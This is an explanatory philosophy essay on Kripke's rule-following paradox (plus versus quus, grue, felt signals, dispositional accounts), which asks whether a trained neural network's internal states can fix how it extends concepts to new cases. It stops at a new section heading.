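# Rule-following and concept extension: can a learned system's internal states fix how it applies concepts to new cases?

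## The question and Kripke's example of plus and quus

The rule-following problem is a problem in the philosophy of language and mind, and its standard example is the sum 68 + 57. Suppose that a woman has learned to add, and that she has so far added only numbers smaller than 57. Someone now asks her for 68 + 57 and she answers 125. The problem is to say what makes 125 the right answer for her to give, when neither her lessons nor her practice ever touched this sum. The same question arises for any concept that people learn from finitely many examples and then apply to cases outside those examples. That further step is concept extension. (A concept's extension, without the "concept" in front, is the set of cases to which it correctly applies.)

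The problem comes mainly from sections 138 to 242 of *Philosophical Investigations* (1953), by the Austrian philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein. Most people now discuss the version that the American philosopher Saul Kripke gave in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Kripke warned that Wittgenstein might not have approved of this version, and commentators often credit the argument to a composite figure called "Kripkenstein".

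The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) uses a number series to illustrate the analogy between following a rule and meaning something by a word. Someone who has written 2, 4, 6, 8, 10 under the rule "add 2" continues correctly with 12, 14, 16 and incorrectly with 13, 19, 20. Similarly, someone who means blue by "blue" applies the word correctly to a US postbox and incorrectly to a ripe tomato. In both cases, the person already seems to have something, a rule or a meaning, that determines which new answers or uses accord with it. Kripke asks what that something could be.

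### Plus, quus and grue

Kripke imagines a sceptic who tells the woman that she should have answered 5. When she used "+" in the past, the sceptic suggests, she never meant addition by it. She meant a different function, quaddition, or quus for short:

quus(x, y) = x + y, if x and y are both smaller than 57

quus(x, y) = 5, otherwise

Quus is odd, but it is a perfectly well-defined function, and people could have chosen to use "+" for it.

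| Problem | Plus | Quus |
|---|---|---|
| 2 + 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 12 + 10 | 22 | 22 |
| 55 + 55 | 110 | 110 |
| 56 + 56 | 112 | 112 |
| 68 + 57 | 125 | 5 |

There are 3,249 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 0 to 56, and the two functions agree on every one of them. So even if the woman had worked through all 3,249 without a slip and had kept the paper, her record would fit the claim that she was adding and the claim that she was "quadding" equally well. (Summaries of the example often let her past sums run up to 57, which is strictly one too many, since quus already gives 5 for 57 + 1.)

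The threshold in the example is arbitrary. Real people have added numbers much larger than 56, but each person adds only finitely many numbers in her life. There is always some number larger than any she has added, and the sceptic can put the threshold there. He can also vary the results that the rule gives past the threshold. Any rule that agrees with the intended one on every case met so far, but differs on some other case, is a quus-like rival, and there are infinitely many such rules.

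A more promising reply is that she learned a general procedure rather than a list of sums: count out one heap, count out another, push them together and count the lot. But the sceptic can ask what she meant by "count". Perhaps she meant "quount", which gives the same answer as counting unless the heap was made by joining two heaps, at least one of which held 57 or more things. In that case the answer is 5. The lecture slides *Kripkenstein*, from the University of Notre Dame, make the general point that any algorithm for addition uses further symbols, which the sceptic can reinterpret too. They also point out that many people mean addition by "+" but could not state an algorithm for it. I find this objection to the appeal to a procedure at least as strong as the first.

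The sceptic agrees that 125 is the sum of 68 and 57. *Going on as one ought* (Ginsborg 2020) explains that Kripke separates this arithmetical sense in which 125 is correct from a "metalinguistic" sense, in which 125 is correct only if "plus", as the woman intended the word in the past, stood for the function that yields 125 for these numbers. The sceptic challenges only the claim that 125 is correct in the metalinguistic sense.

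The same problem arises for words that have nothing to do with numbers. The American philosopher Nelson Goodman invented the predicate "grue" for a puzzle about evidence. It applies to green things before some chosen date t and to blue things from t onwards. If t lies in the future, every correct use of "green" so far would also have been correct if the word meant grue, just as the small sums fit both plus and quus. But after t, a speaker who meant grue should call a blue postbox "green", and a speaker who meant green should not.

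### The sceptical argument

If the sceptic is wrong, Kripke reasons, something must make him wrong. There must be a meaning-constituting fact, that is, a fact in virtue of which the woman meant plus and not quus, as opposed to mere evidence that she did. Miller (2024), in *Kripke's Wittgenstein's Skepticism about Rules and Meaning*, boils the argument down to two premises and a conclusion. With Kripke's two conditions on such a fact written in, it runs:

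1. If the woman means addition by "+", then some fact about her mental life, her behavioural dispositions (her tendencies to respond in certain ways in certain circumstances, whether or not these arise) or her social history constitutes her meaning addition.
2. Such a fact must pick out the right extension for "+" and exclude every quus-like rival. This is the extensionality condition.
3. Such a fact must also show why 125 is the answer she should give, and not only the one she will give. This is the normativity condition.
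4. No fact about her mental life, dispositions or social history meets both conditions.
5. So she does not mean addition by "+".

The sceptic first questions only what she meant in the past, because he needs words to state his challenge and can't coherently doubt what they mean while he is using them. But if no fact fixed what she meant by "+" then, no fact fixes what she means by it now. The same argument applies to every other word, so if it works, nobody means anything by any word.

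The sceptic's conclusion is hard to believe, and Kripke himself called it "insane and intolerable". In an example from *Kripkenstein*, someone buys two textbooks priced at $68 and $57 and says to himself that 57 + 68 = 5, so he owes five dollars. Surely he has said something false, yet the equation was true if he meant quus by "+". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, George Wilson was the first to insist on separating the claim that no fact of the kind the sceptic wants exists from the claim that no one means anything. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts the first claim and rejects the second, and he uses the shared practice of a community to explain when its members may say that a speaker means addition.

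Premise 4 carries most of the weight, and Kripke defends it by elimination. Besides the general instruction already discussed, he considers and rejects:

- a disposition to answer with the sum;
- being, in effect, a machine whose workings embody addition;
- the greater simplicity of the hypothesis that she meant addition;
- a special experience of meaning addition, which she knows by introspection;
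- a mental image that singles addition out;
- a primitive state of meaning addition, which consists in nothing further;
- a grasp of an abstract object, such as a "sense" in the theory of the German logician Gottlob Frege, that itself singles addition out.

Kripke's argument by elimination depends on his list of candidates being complete. Philosophers have since revived several of these candidates and added others, including David Lewis's proposal that some properties are objectively more natural than their rivals and Tyler Burge's appeal to what evolution selected a mind to do.

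Hardly anyone disputes the extensionality condition, since a word that no one could misapply would be meaningless. The normativity condition is more contested, and philosophers don't even agree on what it requires. In an influential 1989 article, Paul Boghossian took it to require only that meaningful words have conditions of correct use. He later decided that this is not normative in any interesting sense, because the speaker "should" say 125 only if she wants to tell the truth, and the meaning of "+" doesn't oblige her to want that. Ginsborg replies that Boghossian left out part of Kripke's claim, which was that the speaker should answer 125 if she intends to accord with her past meaning. This "should" ties her present answer to something about her past, and it also requires a fact that she could cite in defence of her answer. The normativity condition adds little to the extensionality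 condition on Boghossian's reading, but on a stronger reading like Ginsborg's it is a further requirement, which a bare tendency to say 125 looks unlikely to meet.

Reiland (2024), in *Rule-Following II*, argues that this condition, the demand for guidance, applies to words but not to a mind's most basic representations. He uses Kripke's "tabair", which covers any table that is not at the base of the Eiffel Tower and any chair that is, to ask what makes it the case that a mind represents something as a table and not as a tabair. Using a word is normally an intentional act, so it makes sense to demand that the word's meaning guide the speaker and make her use of it reasonable by her own lights. Basic representation can't be an intentional act, because intentional action already presupposes representation. The processing inside a neural network seems closer to basic representation than to deliberate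 speech. If so, it is no objection to a network's internal state that it doesn't guide the network "from the inside". The extensionality condition still applies in full, since table and tabair have different extensions.

### Why perfect memory does not help

The sceptic grants that the woman's memory is flawless, that her calculation is sound, and that she has access to every fact about her mind and behaviour that might bear on the matter. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* notes that he lets her cite any kind of fact, not only facts about outward behaviour. The sceptic claims that she still could not find the fact that makes her an adder rather than a quadder. Kripke says that even an omniscient God would not find it. *Man as the Measure*, a review of Kripke's book in the London Review of Books, likewise says the problem is that the speaker's meaning was never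 fixed on any occasion, rather than that the speaker now struggles to recall a definite past meaning.

This separates the problem from the problem of induction, which goes back to the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume. Hume asked what reason anyone has to expect unobserved cases to resemble observed ones. People can't prove today that the sun will rise tomorrow, but they can wait and see, and an omniscient being would already know. Waiting does not help with plus and quus. If the woman says 125 tomorrow, everyone learns what she said, but the sceptic still asks whether it accorded with what she had meant. Kripke did compare the two problems, since both concern a supposed link from past to future. But Hume's doubt remains even if there are facts about the future, while Kripke's sceptic doubts that there is any fact about what she meant. Grue raises both a puzzle about evidence,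 which is why past emeralds support "all emeralds are green" and not "all emeralds are grue", and a puzzle about meaning, which is what made the word "green" mean green.

Ginsborg reads the argument differently in *Putting Wittgenstein Back into Kripkenstein* (2024). She thinks the threat to meaning comes from a lack of knowledge, and she compares the argument to Descartes's worry that he might be dreaming. The woman can't justify the claim that she meant addition, so she doesn't know that she did, and therefore doesn't know that 125 accords with her earlier uses. But to mean something by a word, one has to know how to go on with it, so she means nothing by "+". Ginsborg thinks this makes the argument stronger, because the usual reading is open to the easy answer that facts about meaning are basic and the sceptic was wrong to ask what they consist in. Her own reply is that a person can know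 how to go on without appealing to what the word meant.

Miller defends the usual reading. His best evidence comes from Kripke's text. Kripke says explicitly that the challenge is "not really an epistemological one", and he uses the omniscient God as a step towards the conclusion that there is no fact about what a speaker means. This is hard to reconcile with an argument about one person's ignorance. Miller also denies that the "easy answer" is easy. Someone who calls meaning basic must still explain how people can know without inference what they mean, when any claim about what they mean must be consistent with what they do in situations they have never considered. If a speaker confidently began to answer 5 for numbers above some threshold, we would ordinarily no longer accept that she had meant addition.

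In *Claudine Verheggen (ed.), Kripke's Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language at 40*, a critical notice of the book that contains both chapters, Tana (2024) finds Ginsborg's link between meaning and knowledge too demanding, because people follow rules competently without knowing that their responses are metalinguistically correct. He is not wholly persuaded by Miller either, and suggests treating the case as one of underdetermination, in which neither evidence nor fact decides between the alternatives. The textual case for Miller seems strong, though both sides reach the same conclusion about meaning. The metaphysical reading adds a clear test, which is to give someone all the facts and see whether any of them determines what the speaker meant.

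### The same example in a neural network

With a person, nobody can run that test. With a small neural network, an observer can come surprisingly close.

A neural network is a long calculation with adjustable numbers called weights. A simple network might receive two numbers and output a third. Its first layer multiplies the inputs by some of the weights, adds up the products, and applies a simple fixed function to the totals. Each later layer does much the same with the previous layer's results, until the last layer produces the output. The intermediate results are called activations. To train the network, a program feeds in an example such as 12 + 10, compares the output with the target of 22, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats this across many examples. After training, the weights stay fixed, and only the activations change with each new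 input.

Suppose that an engineer trains such a network on sums of numbers from 0 to 56 until it makes no errors. She may hold back some pairs, such as 31 + 44, and test the network on those. Correct answers show that the network has not merely stored the examples, but they can't distinguish plus from quus, because the two functions agree on every pair in that range. The functions give different answers for 68 + 57, which is an out-of-distribution case, an input that differs systematically from those used in training.

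We can now ask what the network will output for 68 + 57, which output would be correct, and how an observer could tell.

A network's weights determine its output for any given input, leaving aside networks that add a random choice at the end. The output is computed by arithmetic, so anyone with a copy of the network can run it and see the result. The training examples alone do not determine the output. Two networks that fit the same small sums perfectly may have different weights and give different outputs for 68 + 57, and the output need not be 125 or 5, but might be 112 or 97.3.

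Which output would be correct is a separate question from which output the network produces. Suppose it outputs 5. We could say that it computes addition and has made a mistake, or that it computes quus and has made none. Both descriptions fit the same weights, activations and output. The engineer will say that 125 was correct because she built the network to add, and that standard works well for practical purposes. But it rests on her intentions and not on anything in the network, and Kripke's sceptic would ask what made her intention one about plus rather than quus. The philosophical dispute is whether anything inside the network or the engineer determines which answer would be correct, and not only which answer is given.

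An observer can learn the output for one new sum by running the network. To predict outputs over a whole range of sums without running each one, she needs to understand the calculation, and internal states may be excellent evidence of how it works. But evidence of what the network will output does not make that output correct. If a run yields 125 for 68 + 57, it rules out Kripke's original quus as a description of what the network does, but it does not rule out any function that first differs from addition at some larger number.

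Unlike someone studying a person, the observer can record every weight and every activation, so there is much less reason to suspect that the decisive internal fact is out of reach. She may still not understand the numbers, because a complete list of weights doesn't include a description of the rule they implement. This is ordinary ignorance, of the kind that Kripke's sceptic agreed to set aside.

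## Whether a feeling or mental image can fix a concept

The most natural place to look for what the woman meant by "+" is her own experience. She might say that meaning addition feels a certain way, that she recognises the feeling directly, and that she had it every time she added. Someone studying the trained network might similarly point to an activation that rises whenever the network handles a sum. Both are felt signals. A felt signal is an introspectible feeling, or an internal state playing a similar role, that accompanies or prompts the application of a concept. (The term doesn't imply that a network feels anything.)

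### The headache and the cube

Kripke discusses this candidate on pages 41 to 43 of his book. He imagines getting a headache with a very special quality whenever he thinks of the "+" sign, and argues that the headache would not help him decide between 125 and 5. If he took it to indicate 125, the sceptic could reply that it indicates 5, and nothing about the headache would prove the sceptic wrong.

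The example is a little unfair, since a headache that comes with the sign is the same whatever the answer. A better candidate is a feeling that comes with the answers, so that 125 feels right to the woman and 5 feels wrong. This feeling at least distinguishes the two numbers. But she has it only for answers that she actually considers, and for almost all sums she never considers any. It can also accompany a wrong answer, as anyone who has confidently forgotten to carry a one will know. (Ginsborg's idea that a speaker takes her own response to be appropriate is a different proposal, because Ginsborg doesn't suppose that the speaker reads the answer off a feeling.)

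Wittgenstein also gives cases in which the feeling does not match the competence. In section 160 of the *Investigations*, a man under the influence of a drug reads aloud a text he has never seen. He really is reading, even though it feels to him as though he is reciting something he knows by heart.

A mental image looks more promising than a feeling because it resembles things, but it does not fix a concept by itself, according to an argument of Wittgenstein's that Kripke takes up. Suppose a drawing of a cube comes to mind whenever someone hears "cube". The drawing fits an object only under some method of projection, a way of matching lines on paper to edges in space, and it is easy to think of a method under which the same drawing fits a triangular prism. *The view that introspectible mental states determine meaning*, a note on Arif Ahmed's book about Kripke, describes how someone who takes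 the drawing in this way might end up using "cube" for all prisms.

The person might also imagine the method of projection, perhaps as two cubes with lines joining their corners. Wittgenstein answers that people could apply this picture in more than one way too. He grants that the drawing of a cube strongly suggests one use to us. This reflects what people find natural, but the drawing alone does not make a different use a mistake.

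By 1989 this part of Kripke's argument was widely accepted. Boghossian's *The Rule-Following Considerations* (1989) treats it as a lesson of the *Investigations* that a speaker's actual use of a symbol and her qualitative states, even together, do not capture what it is for the symbol to have a meaning. Boghossian considers Kripke's rejection of dispositional accounts of meaning much more controversial.

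### The sensation diary

In section 258 of the *Investigations*, Wittgenstein imagines a man who keeps a diary about a recurring sensation. The sensation has no outward sign, and he has no word for it. When it first comes, say on a Monday, he concentrates on it and writes "S" in his calendar. He resolves to write "S" again whenever he has it. On Friday he feels something and has to decide whether it is S.

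He can only compare Friday's sensation with Monday's as he now remembers it. If he misremembers Monday's, he will write "S" anyway and feel just as sure. Wittgenstein concludes that whatever seems right to the man is right, so it makes no sense to speak of "right" here. Wittgenstein later compares checking one memory against another with buying several copies of the same morning paper to make sure its report is true.

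The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Private Language* notes that some readers have taken the argument to commit Wittgenstein to verificationism, roughly the doctrine that a claim has no meaning if nobody could check it. Kripke's sceptic grants that the woman's memory is flawless, so the diary would not support the sceptic's case if it showed only that memory is fallible.

But even a flawless memory gives the diarist only one example of S, not a rule for extending "S" to new sensations. Suppose he recalls Monday's sensation exactly and finds that Friday's is a little duller and slightly further to the left. Whether Friday's sensation is S depends on which differences matter and how large they may be, and he settled neither point by concentrating hard on Monday's sensation.

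With a network, there is no need to worry about misremembering an earlier state. An engineer can save Monday's activations to a file, record Friday's, and calculate that their similarity is 0.94 on some scale, and anyone can repeat the calculation. But this doesn't settle whether 0.94 is close enough for the two states to count as the same. A decorator matching colors to a paint chart faces a similar question, although he usually has colleagues to correct him if he misreads it.

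### An item that scores 0.52

Suppose a system trained on five items calls an item green when an inner signal exceeds 0.5. The next item is a bluish tile.

| Item | Signal | Verdict with threshold 0.5 | Verdict with threshold 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | 0.93 | green | green |
| Emerald | 0.88 | green | green |
| Lime | 0.81 | green | green |
| Cobalt glass | 0.11 | not green | not green |
| Tomato | 0.04 | not green | not green |
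| Bluish tile (new) | 0.52 | green | not green |

The system calls the tile green because its threshold is 0.5, but having that threshold doesn't make the answer correct. The five lessons don't determine whether the answer is correct either, because any threshold between 0.11 and 0.81 sorts their items perfectly.

Someone could insist that by "green" the system just means "scores above 0.5". Then its verdict on the tile is correct, but so is every other verdict it could reach by this method. If a faulty lamp had raised the tile's score from 0.47, we would want to say that the lamp had misled the system. On this definition it had not, since the score really was above 0.5. To count the verdict as a mistake, we have to say which lighting is the right lighting, and the signal carries no information about that. (The general difficulty of telling a mistake from a correct use of some other concept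 is the error problem, which also troubles accounts based on dispositions.)

The threshold also does not rule out grue. Grass scores 0.93 today and will score 0.93 after the chosen date t, but the score does not show whether it should prompt the word "green" forever or only until t.

The argument now depends on what makes the signal a signal for green. One answer is that it makes the system say "green". This answer is natural for a network, where an activation of 0.52 has no effect on the output until later weights act on it. If an engineer reverses the sign of the relevant weights and adjusts the threshold to match, the same 0.52 leads to "not green". On this answer, the connection between state and response is what matters, so the view has become a claim about dispositions. That claim may be a good one, but the feeling plays no part in fixing the concept.

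The other answer, available only for beings with experiences, is that the signal is a signal for green because of how it feels. This leaves unexplained how the feeling bears on new cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a common conception of "qualia", the felt qualities of experience, on which they are open to introspection and do not represent anything. If feelings are like this, a feeling has no more to do with 125 than with 5 until something else connects them. If a rule for reading the feeling connects them, the sceptic can ask which rule it was. If a habit of responding to the feeling in a certain way connects them, the answer relies on dispositions again.

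### Experiences with content of their own

The strongest reply is that some experiences may be about something because of how they feel, and so need no interpretation. Philosophers who apply this view to thought usually appeal to cognitive phenomenology, the supposed distinctive experience of thinking or understanding something, beyond images and sensations. On their view, when the woman understood "plus", her experience was already about addition, so she didn't have to interpret it as she would a headache.

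Galen Strawson, in *Mental Reality* (1994), compares a Frenchman with an Englishman who knows no French as they listen to the news in French. Both hear the same sounds, but Strawson thinks their experiences differ because only the Frenchman has the experience of understanding. David Pitt argued in 2004 from people's ability to know what they are thinking, usually without inference, and to tell one thought from another. Pitt claims that they could not do this unless each kind of thought had its own distinctive feel, and that this feel makes it the thought it is.

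Terence Horgan and George Graham apply the idea to the problem of rival interpretations. They hold that what it is like to think a thought settles which content it has, where outward behaviour and causal links would leave several candidates open. Angela Mendelovici defends a more modest version in *The Phenomenal Basis of Intentionality* (2018). She thinks the content we experience in thought is often rather thin, and that we supply the rest by taking ourselves to mean something richer.

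Kripke's headache example is no objection to these philosophers, who agree that a headache doesn't mean addition. But the experience of understanding "plus" may not be specific enough to answer the sceptic. Strawson's example supports a difference in experience between understanding a sentence and not understanding it. Answering the sceptic requires a difference between understanding "plus" as plus and understanding it as quus or any other rival, including functions that diverge from addition only for numbers too long for anyone to write down.

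Introspection gives little support for differences as fine as these. Saad (2023) is sympathetic to cognitive phenomenology, but he reports in *Does Cognitive Phenomenology Support Dualism?* that he can't tell apart the experience of "plus" meaning plus and the experience of "minus" meaning minus. Plus and minus give different answers for nearly every pair of numbers that a child meets in school. If he can't feel that difference, it would be surprising if he could feel the difference between addition and a function that departs from it at some enormous number. Experiences may differ in ways that introspection misses, but a defender who relies on this gives up much of the appeal of Pitt's argument, which began from how easily people know their own thoughts.

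This is less of a problem for Mendelovici, since she doesn't need the experience to contain the whole of addition. She must still explain how a person takes a thin content to stand for a rich one. Her explanation relies partly on what the person is disposed to accept on reflection, and the sceptic will want to examine those dispositions.

In "Does Phenomenology Ground Mental Content?" (2013), Adam Pautz argues against giving cognitive phenomenology this role, using imagined cases in which it is absent, altered, or cut off from the rest of a person's life. If a woman had all our sensations and reasoned and acted just as we do, but lacked any extra experience of thinking, she would still seem to have thoughts about addition. And if the extra experience were present without any of its usual connections to perception, inference and action, it's hard to see why it would be about addition. Pautz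 still gives sensory experience a large part in fixing content, because it supplies a person's evidence, which helps to rule out deviant interpretations of what she thinks.

These cases rest on intuition, and a committed defender of cognitive phenomenology can report different intuitions. But the cases do challenge a claim the defender needs, that the experience itself, rather than what normally accompanies it, fixes the concept.

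### What Mary could not work out

Goff (2012), in *Does Mary know I experience plus rather than quus?*, argues that if the experience of understanding "plus" does have plus as its content, this would be a serious problem for physicalism, the view that all facts are physical facts. He adapts Frank Jackson's thought experiment about Mary, who has spent her life in a black-and-white room and knows every physical fact about colour vision. When she first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. If she does, her physical knowledge, though complete, did not include every fact.

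Goff's Mary studies the brain of a man who hears the word "plus" and understands it. In Saad's reconstruction, the argument goes roughly like this:

1. Mary knows every physical fact about what is going on inside the man.
2. Conscious experience is inside the head.
3. So if the man's experiencing "plus" as meaning plus is a physical fact, Mary knows it.
4. She doesn't know it, because all her information fits quus equally well.
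5. If she had access to his experience, she would learn that he experiences "plus" as meaning plus rather than quus.
6. So there is a fact about his experience that is not physical.

Step 2 rules out the usual explanations of content. Many philosophers hold that a thought is about cows because cows tend to cause it, or because its evolved function is to indicate cows. These explanations appeal to facts about the thinker's surroundings and history. Goff reasons that such facts can't give an experience its content if the experience is wholly in the head and has its content by its own nature.

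Mary could in principle calculate from the man's brain that he would answer 125 to 68 + 57. If the man's answers show what he means, this rules out Kripke's original quus. To keep step 4, Goff has to deny that they show this, or use a rival that differs from addition only for numbers too large for the man's brain to handle. The argument is therefore only as strong as Kripke's case against dispositions.

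Saad thinks Goff's conclusion is right but the argument needs repair. He says that whether consciousness is inside the head is an empirical question, and that according to several theories of perception it is not. Many people who believe in cognitive phenomenology don't believe that anyone experiences a meaning as specific as plus. The words "rather than quus" also cause a problem, because even with access to the man's experience of plus, Mary couldn't rule out that he also experienced quus unless she also knew that she had been told everything.

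In Saad's version, Mary starts out knowing all the physical facts, inside and outside the head, and all the facts about the man's sensations. She learns something further when she gains access to his experience of thinking. Saad concludes that cognitive phenomenology, if it exists, adds to the case for dualism, the view that experiences are neither identical with physical states nor grounded in them. One reason is that some replies to Jackson don't carry over. A physicalist can suggest that redness is on the surface of the tomato, so a Mary who knew everything about tomatoes would know about redness too. It is much less clear what it would mean for the character of understanding "plus" to be on the surface of anything.

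Saad's argument is a better one against physicalism than Goff's, but it is less relevant to the sceptic. It no longer requires that anyone experiences plus as opposed to quus, and Saad keeps that case only as an illustration. Neither version explains how an experience could settle the answer to 68 + 57. Goff assumes that it does and asks what follows. If he is right about what follows, an experience with its own content is the least helpful candidate for anyone who hopes to identify concepts from the internal states of a brain or a network, because a complete record of the physical states would not reveal it.

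### Quadders and zombies

Hattiangadi (2024), in *Quadders and Zombies*, reaches a similar conclusion without relying on an experience of meaning. Her target is the claim that intentionality, the "aboutness" of thought and speech, supervenes on the physical. This claim says that two worlds can't differ in what anyone thinks or means unless they also differ physically. She describes two kinds of creature that would refute it. Both are minimal physical duplicates of us, which means that they match us in every physical respect and have nothing extra added. Quadders mean quaddition by "plus". Her zombies mean nothing and think about nothing. (In most philosophical writing a zombie lacks consciousness, so the word has a different sense here.)

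The quadder is a physical duplicate of the woman, so like her it says 125 when someone asks for 68 + 57. By its own standards, it should have said 5. It makes the same sort of mistake with every large sum without noticing, and it could live its whole life among adders without anyone finding out.

If quadders are possible, then no physical fact, inside the head or outside it, makes the woman an adder. But quadders may be describable without being possible. To address this, Hattiangadi draws on Kripke's earlier book *Naming and Necessity*. Kripke says that when we seem to imagine heat without the motion of molecules, we are really imagining something else that causes the sensation of heat. He thinks a similar explanation fails for pain, since anything that feels like pain is pain. It is less clear that meaning resembles pain in this respect, because if meaning addition has no special feel,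 nothing about meaning corresponds to this fact about pain. Someone who thinks that dispositions fix meaning will also say that quadders are impossible, because a being with all of the woman's dispositions would mean what she means. Describing quadders helps show what is at stake in that dispute, but it probably won't persuade anyone who has already taken a side.

### Content from relations among neurons

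In *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks*, Lässig (2025) takes the opposite view and argues that a brain state that underlies seeing a red square can't equally well encode seeing a green triangle. A string of bits, by contrast, may be a picture under one decoding scheme and a piece of music under another. If experience depends on the brain alone, something in the brain must determine what its states represent, with no outside decoder. Lässig proposes that relations among neural states do this.

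Lässig defines the ambiguity of a representation as

Ambiguity = H(I | R)

Here R is the representation, I is its interpretation, and H is conditional entropy, the uncertainty about I that remains once R is known. The uncertainty is log₂ 10, or about 3.32 bits, if a neuron is equally likely to stand for any of the ten digits, and zero if it can stand for only one.

The experiment used small networks trained to classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. Each network had ten output neurons, one for each digit, and each output neuron had 50 incoming weights. Lässig calculated how similar each output neuron's weights were to those of every other output neuron, which gave a ten-by-ten table for each network. Lässig averaged the tables of five networks with known labels to make a reference table. For each of ten further networks, Lässig ignored the labels, tried all 3,628,800 orderings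 of the ten neurons, and chose the one whose table was closest to the reference.

Some of the networks were trained with dropout, which randomly switches off part of the network during training (here 20 per cent of the hidden neurons). Lässig also trained a separate network, a "learned decoder", to guess labels from the similarity tables. Another test involved predicting how far an input neuron's pixel lies from the centre of the image. An R² of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean no better than guessing the average distance.

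| Test | Dropout | Standard training | Untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit of an output neuron, by matching tables | 100% | 38% | 12% |
| Digit of an output neuron, by learned decoder | 75% | 25% | 10% |
| Distance of an input pixel from the centre (R²) | 0.695 | 0.844 | about 0 |

Guessing would identify 10 per cent of the digits, so the perfect score is striking, even though it comes from only ten test networks. Matching also worked well between networks with different numbers of hidden neurons. With only two output neurons, it necessarily fell to chance because the similarity of A to B equals that of B to A, which leaves nothing to tell them apart.

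The standard networks' output neurons are highly ambiguous by Lässig's measure, yet these networks recognised digits about as well as the dropout networks did. This result fits the proposal less well, because it means a network can apply a concept such as "seven" to new images successfully without much of whatever the measure captures.

Lässig anticipates the objection that the matching procedure is itself an outside decoder, and replies that the procedure discovers structure in the networks, whereas a file format imposes a convention. This seems partly fair, since the similarities are real and nobody chose them. But the procedure needs reference networks with known labels, and the list of possible interpretations contains only the ten digits. Lässig acknowledges that the experiment measures ambiguity given a context, which includes the dataset and the kind of thing to decode.

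We can test the proposal by adding a quus-like rival to the list. Let "quseven" apply to sevens on a dark background and to ones on a light background. Every MNIST image shows a light digit on a dark background, so "seven" and "quseven" agree on all of them. An experimenter who had labelled the reference neuron "quseven" would have got the same perfect match and concluded, by the same procedure, that the test networks represent quseven.

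If each of the ten digits has one such rival and all 20 interpretations are equally likely, the initial uncertainty is log₂ 20, or 4.32 bits. The similarity table removes 3.32 bits by picking out the right neuron, but one bit remains because the table can't separate a digit from its rival. Lässig's score for the reduction in ambiguity therefore drops from a perfect 1 to 0.77. With 1,000 equally likely interpretations for each digit it drops to 0.25, and it approaches zero as the number of rivals grows. Treating the odd interpretations as less likely from the start could avoid this, but then a preference for simple concepts would be excluding the rivals, rather than the relations among neurons.

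If two networks respond differently to a dark seven on a light background, their weights must differ somewhere, and a better measure than a table of similarities might detect the difference. An observer who used the weights this way would be finding out how a network tends to respond to images it has never been given.

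## Dispositions to respond

A tendency of this kind is a disposition, like the fragility of a glass that nobody ever drops. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) observes that nothing an object actually does seems necessary for it to have its dispositions.

This makes dispositions an attractive answer to the sceptic. The woman's record contains no sum with a number above 56, but she was already disposed to answer 125 before anyone asked her about 68 + 57. If this disposition is part of what she meant by "+", she did not mean Kripke's original quus.

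Simple dispositionalism, the theory built on this idea, holds that the woman means addition by "+" if and only if she is disposed to answer every question of the form "x + y = ?" with the sum, and that she means cat by "cat" if and only if she is disposed to apply the word to cats. Its defenders want to explain meaning in terms of something more basic, so they have to describe these dispositions without mentioning what she means, intends or understands. Whether they can do this matters beyond dispositionalism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Boghossian, points out that Kripke's attack also covers theories that derive meaning from causal links between words and things, or from a word's role in reasoning, and these are among the most popular theories in the field.

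### Three problems

The finitude problem arises because addition is defined even for numbers too large for the woman to handle. Nobody could read a number with 10³⁰ digits in a lifetime, so she isn't disposed to give any answer when asked to add two of them. Boghossian calls such numbers "inaccessible". The sceptic can redefine quus so that it gives the sum for accessible numbers and 5 for the rest. Her dispositions fit this function as well as they fit addition.

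The error problem concerns sums a person can do. Imagine a pupil who never carries. To add 19 and 19, she adds 9 and 9 to get 18, writes down the 8, forgets the 1, adds 1 and 1 to get 2, and answers 28. We want to say she has made a mistake. But if her dispositions determine what she means by "+", she means a different function, addition without carrying, and 28 is its correct value for 19 and 19.

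The normativity problem is that a disposition concerns what someone would say, while Kripke thinks that meaning addition bears on what she should say. How much this adds to the error problem depends on how one reads the normativity condition. Guardo (2020), in *Two Epistemological Arguments against Two Semantic Dispositionalisms*, takes Kripke's argument to be about knowledge, and finds it much stronger against a theory of what a speaker has in mind than against a theory of what a word means. The finitude and error problems matter on any reading, because a theory that can't solve them picks out the wrong extension.

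### Large numbers and larger brains

Simon Blackburn answered the finitude problem in 1984 by comparing a person's dispositions to those of a glass. A glass could break in infinitely many places, at infinitely many times and under infinitely many kinds of blow. We can even say that it is disposed to break on Alpha Centauri, because it would break there if the dispositions it has on Earth could operate so far away. This holds even though the glass would decay before anyone got it there. Blackburn thinks that the woman's dispositions extend in the same way to numbers too large for her to work with. The answer that counts is the one she would reach by repeating the procedures she already uses as many times as the sum requires.

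The Stanford Encyclopedia objects that using a procedure is already a case of following a rule, which is what the dispositions had to explain. Blackburn could drop the word "procedure" and say only that the woman would give the sum if her dispositions could operate on inaccessible numbers. Boghossian replied to this claim in 2015 that a glass on Alpha Centauri would still be the same sort of glass, with the same structure, whereas the woman might need a brain the size of the universe to handle inaccessible numbers. With that brain she could also beat Magnus Carlsen at chess, but nobody would say on those grounds that she has the potential to be world champion.

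*Yet Another Victim of Kripkenstein's Monster* (Guardo, 2021) gives a similar example. A diamond cup would break if someone gave it the structure of ordinary glass and then struck it, but this doesn't make the cup fragile now. It is also unclear what the woman would say if she had the larger brain, and Kripke thought we should be agnostic about this. Anyone who is sure she would give the sum is probably assuming that she would still mean addition, and that assumption makes the explanation circular.

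In "Killing Kripkenstein's Monster" (2020), the focus of much of the recent debate, Jared Warren tries, without imagining people with larger brains, to explain how they can be disposed to add very long numbers correctly. A woman may not know 1,091 + 2,906 offhand, but she is disposed to reach 3,997 by working through the columns. Although she would die before finishing a sum with much longer numbers, each column requires only steps she can do, such as adding 7 and 8 and carrying 1. Warren says she has a "composite" disposition to give the sum because these small dispositions would together produce it.

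This seems better than Blackburn's proposal, since the woman actually has each of the small dispositions. But she will never exercise 10³⁰ of them in sequence, so no overall disposition of hers confirms that this is the right way to combine them. Warren himself accepts that ruling out the rival functions depends on solving the error problem.

### Stable answers in normal conditions

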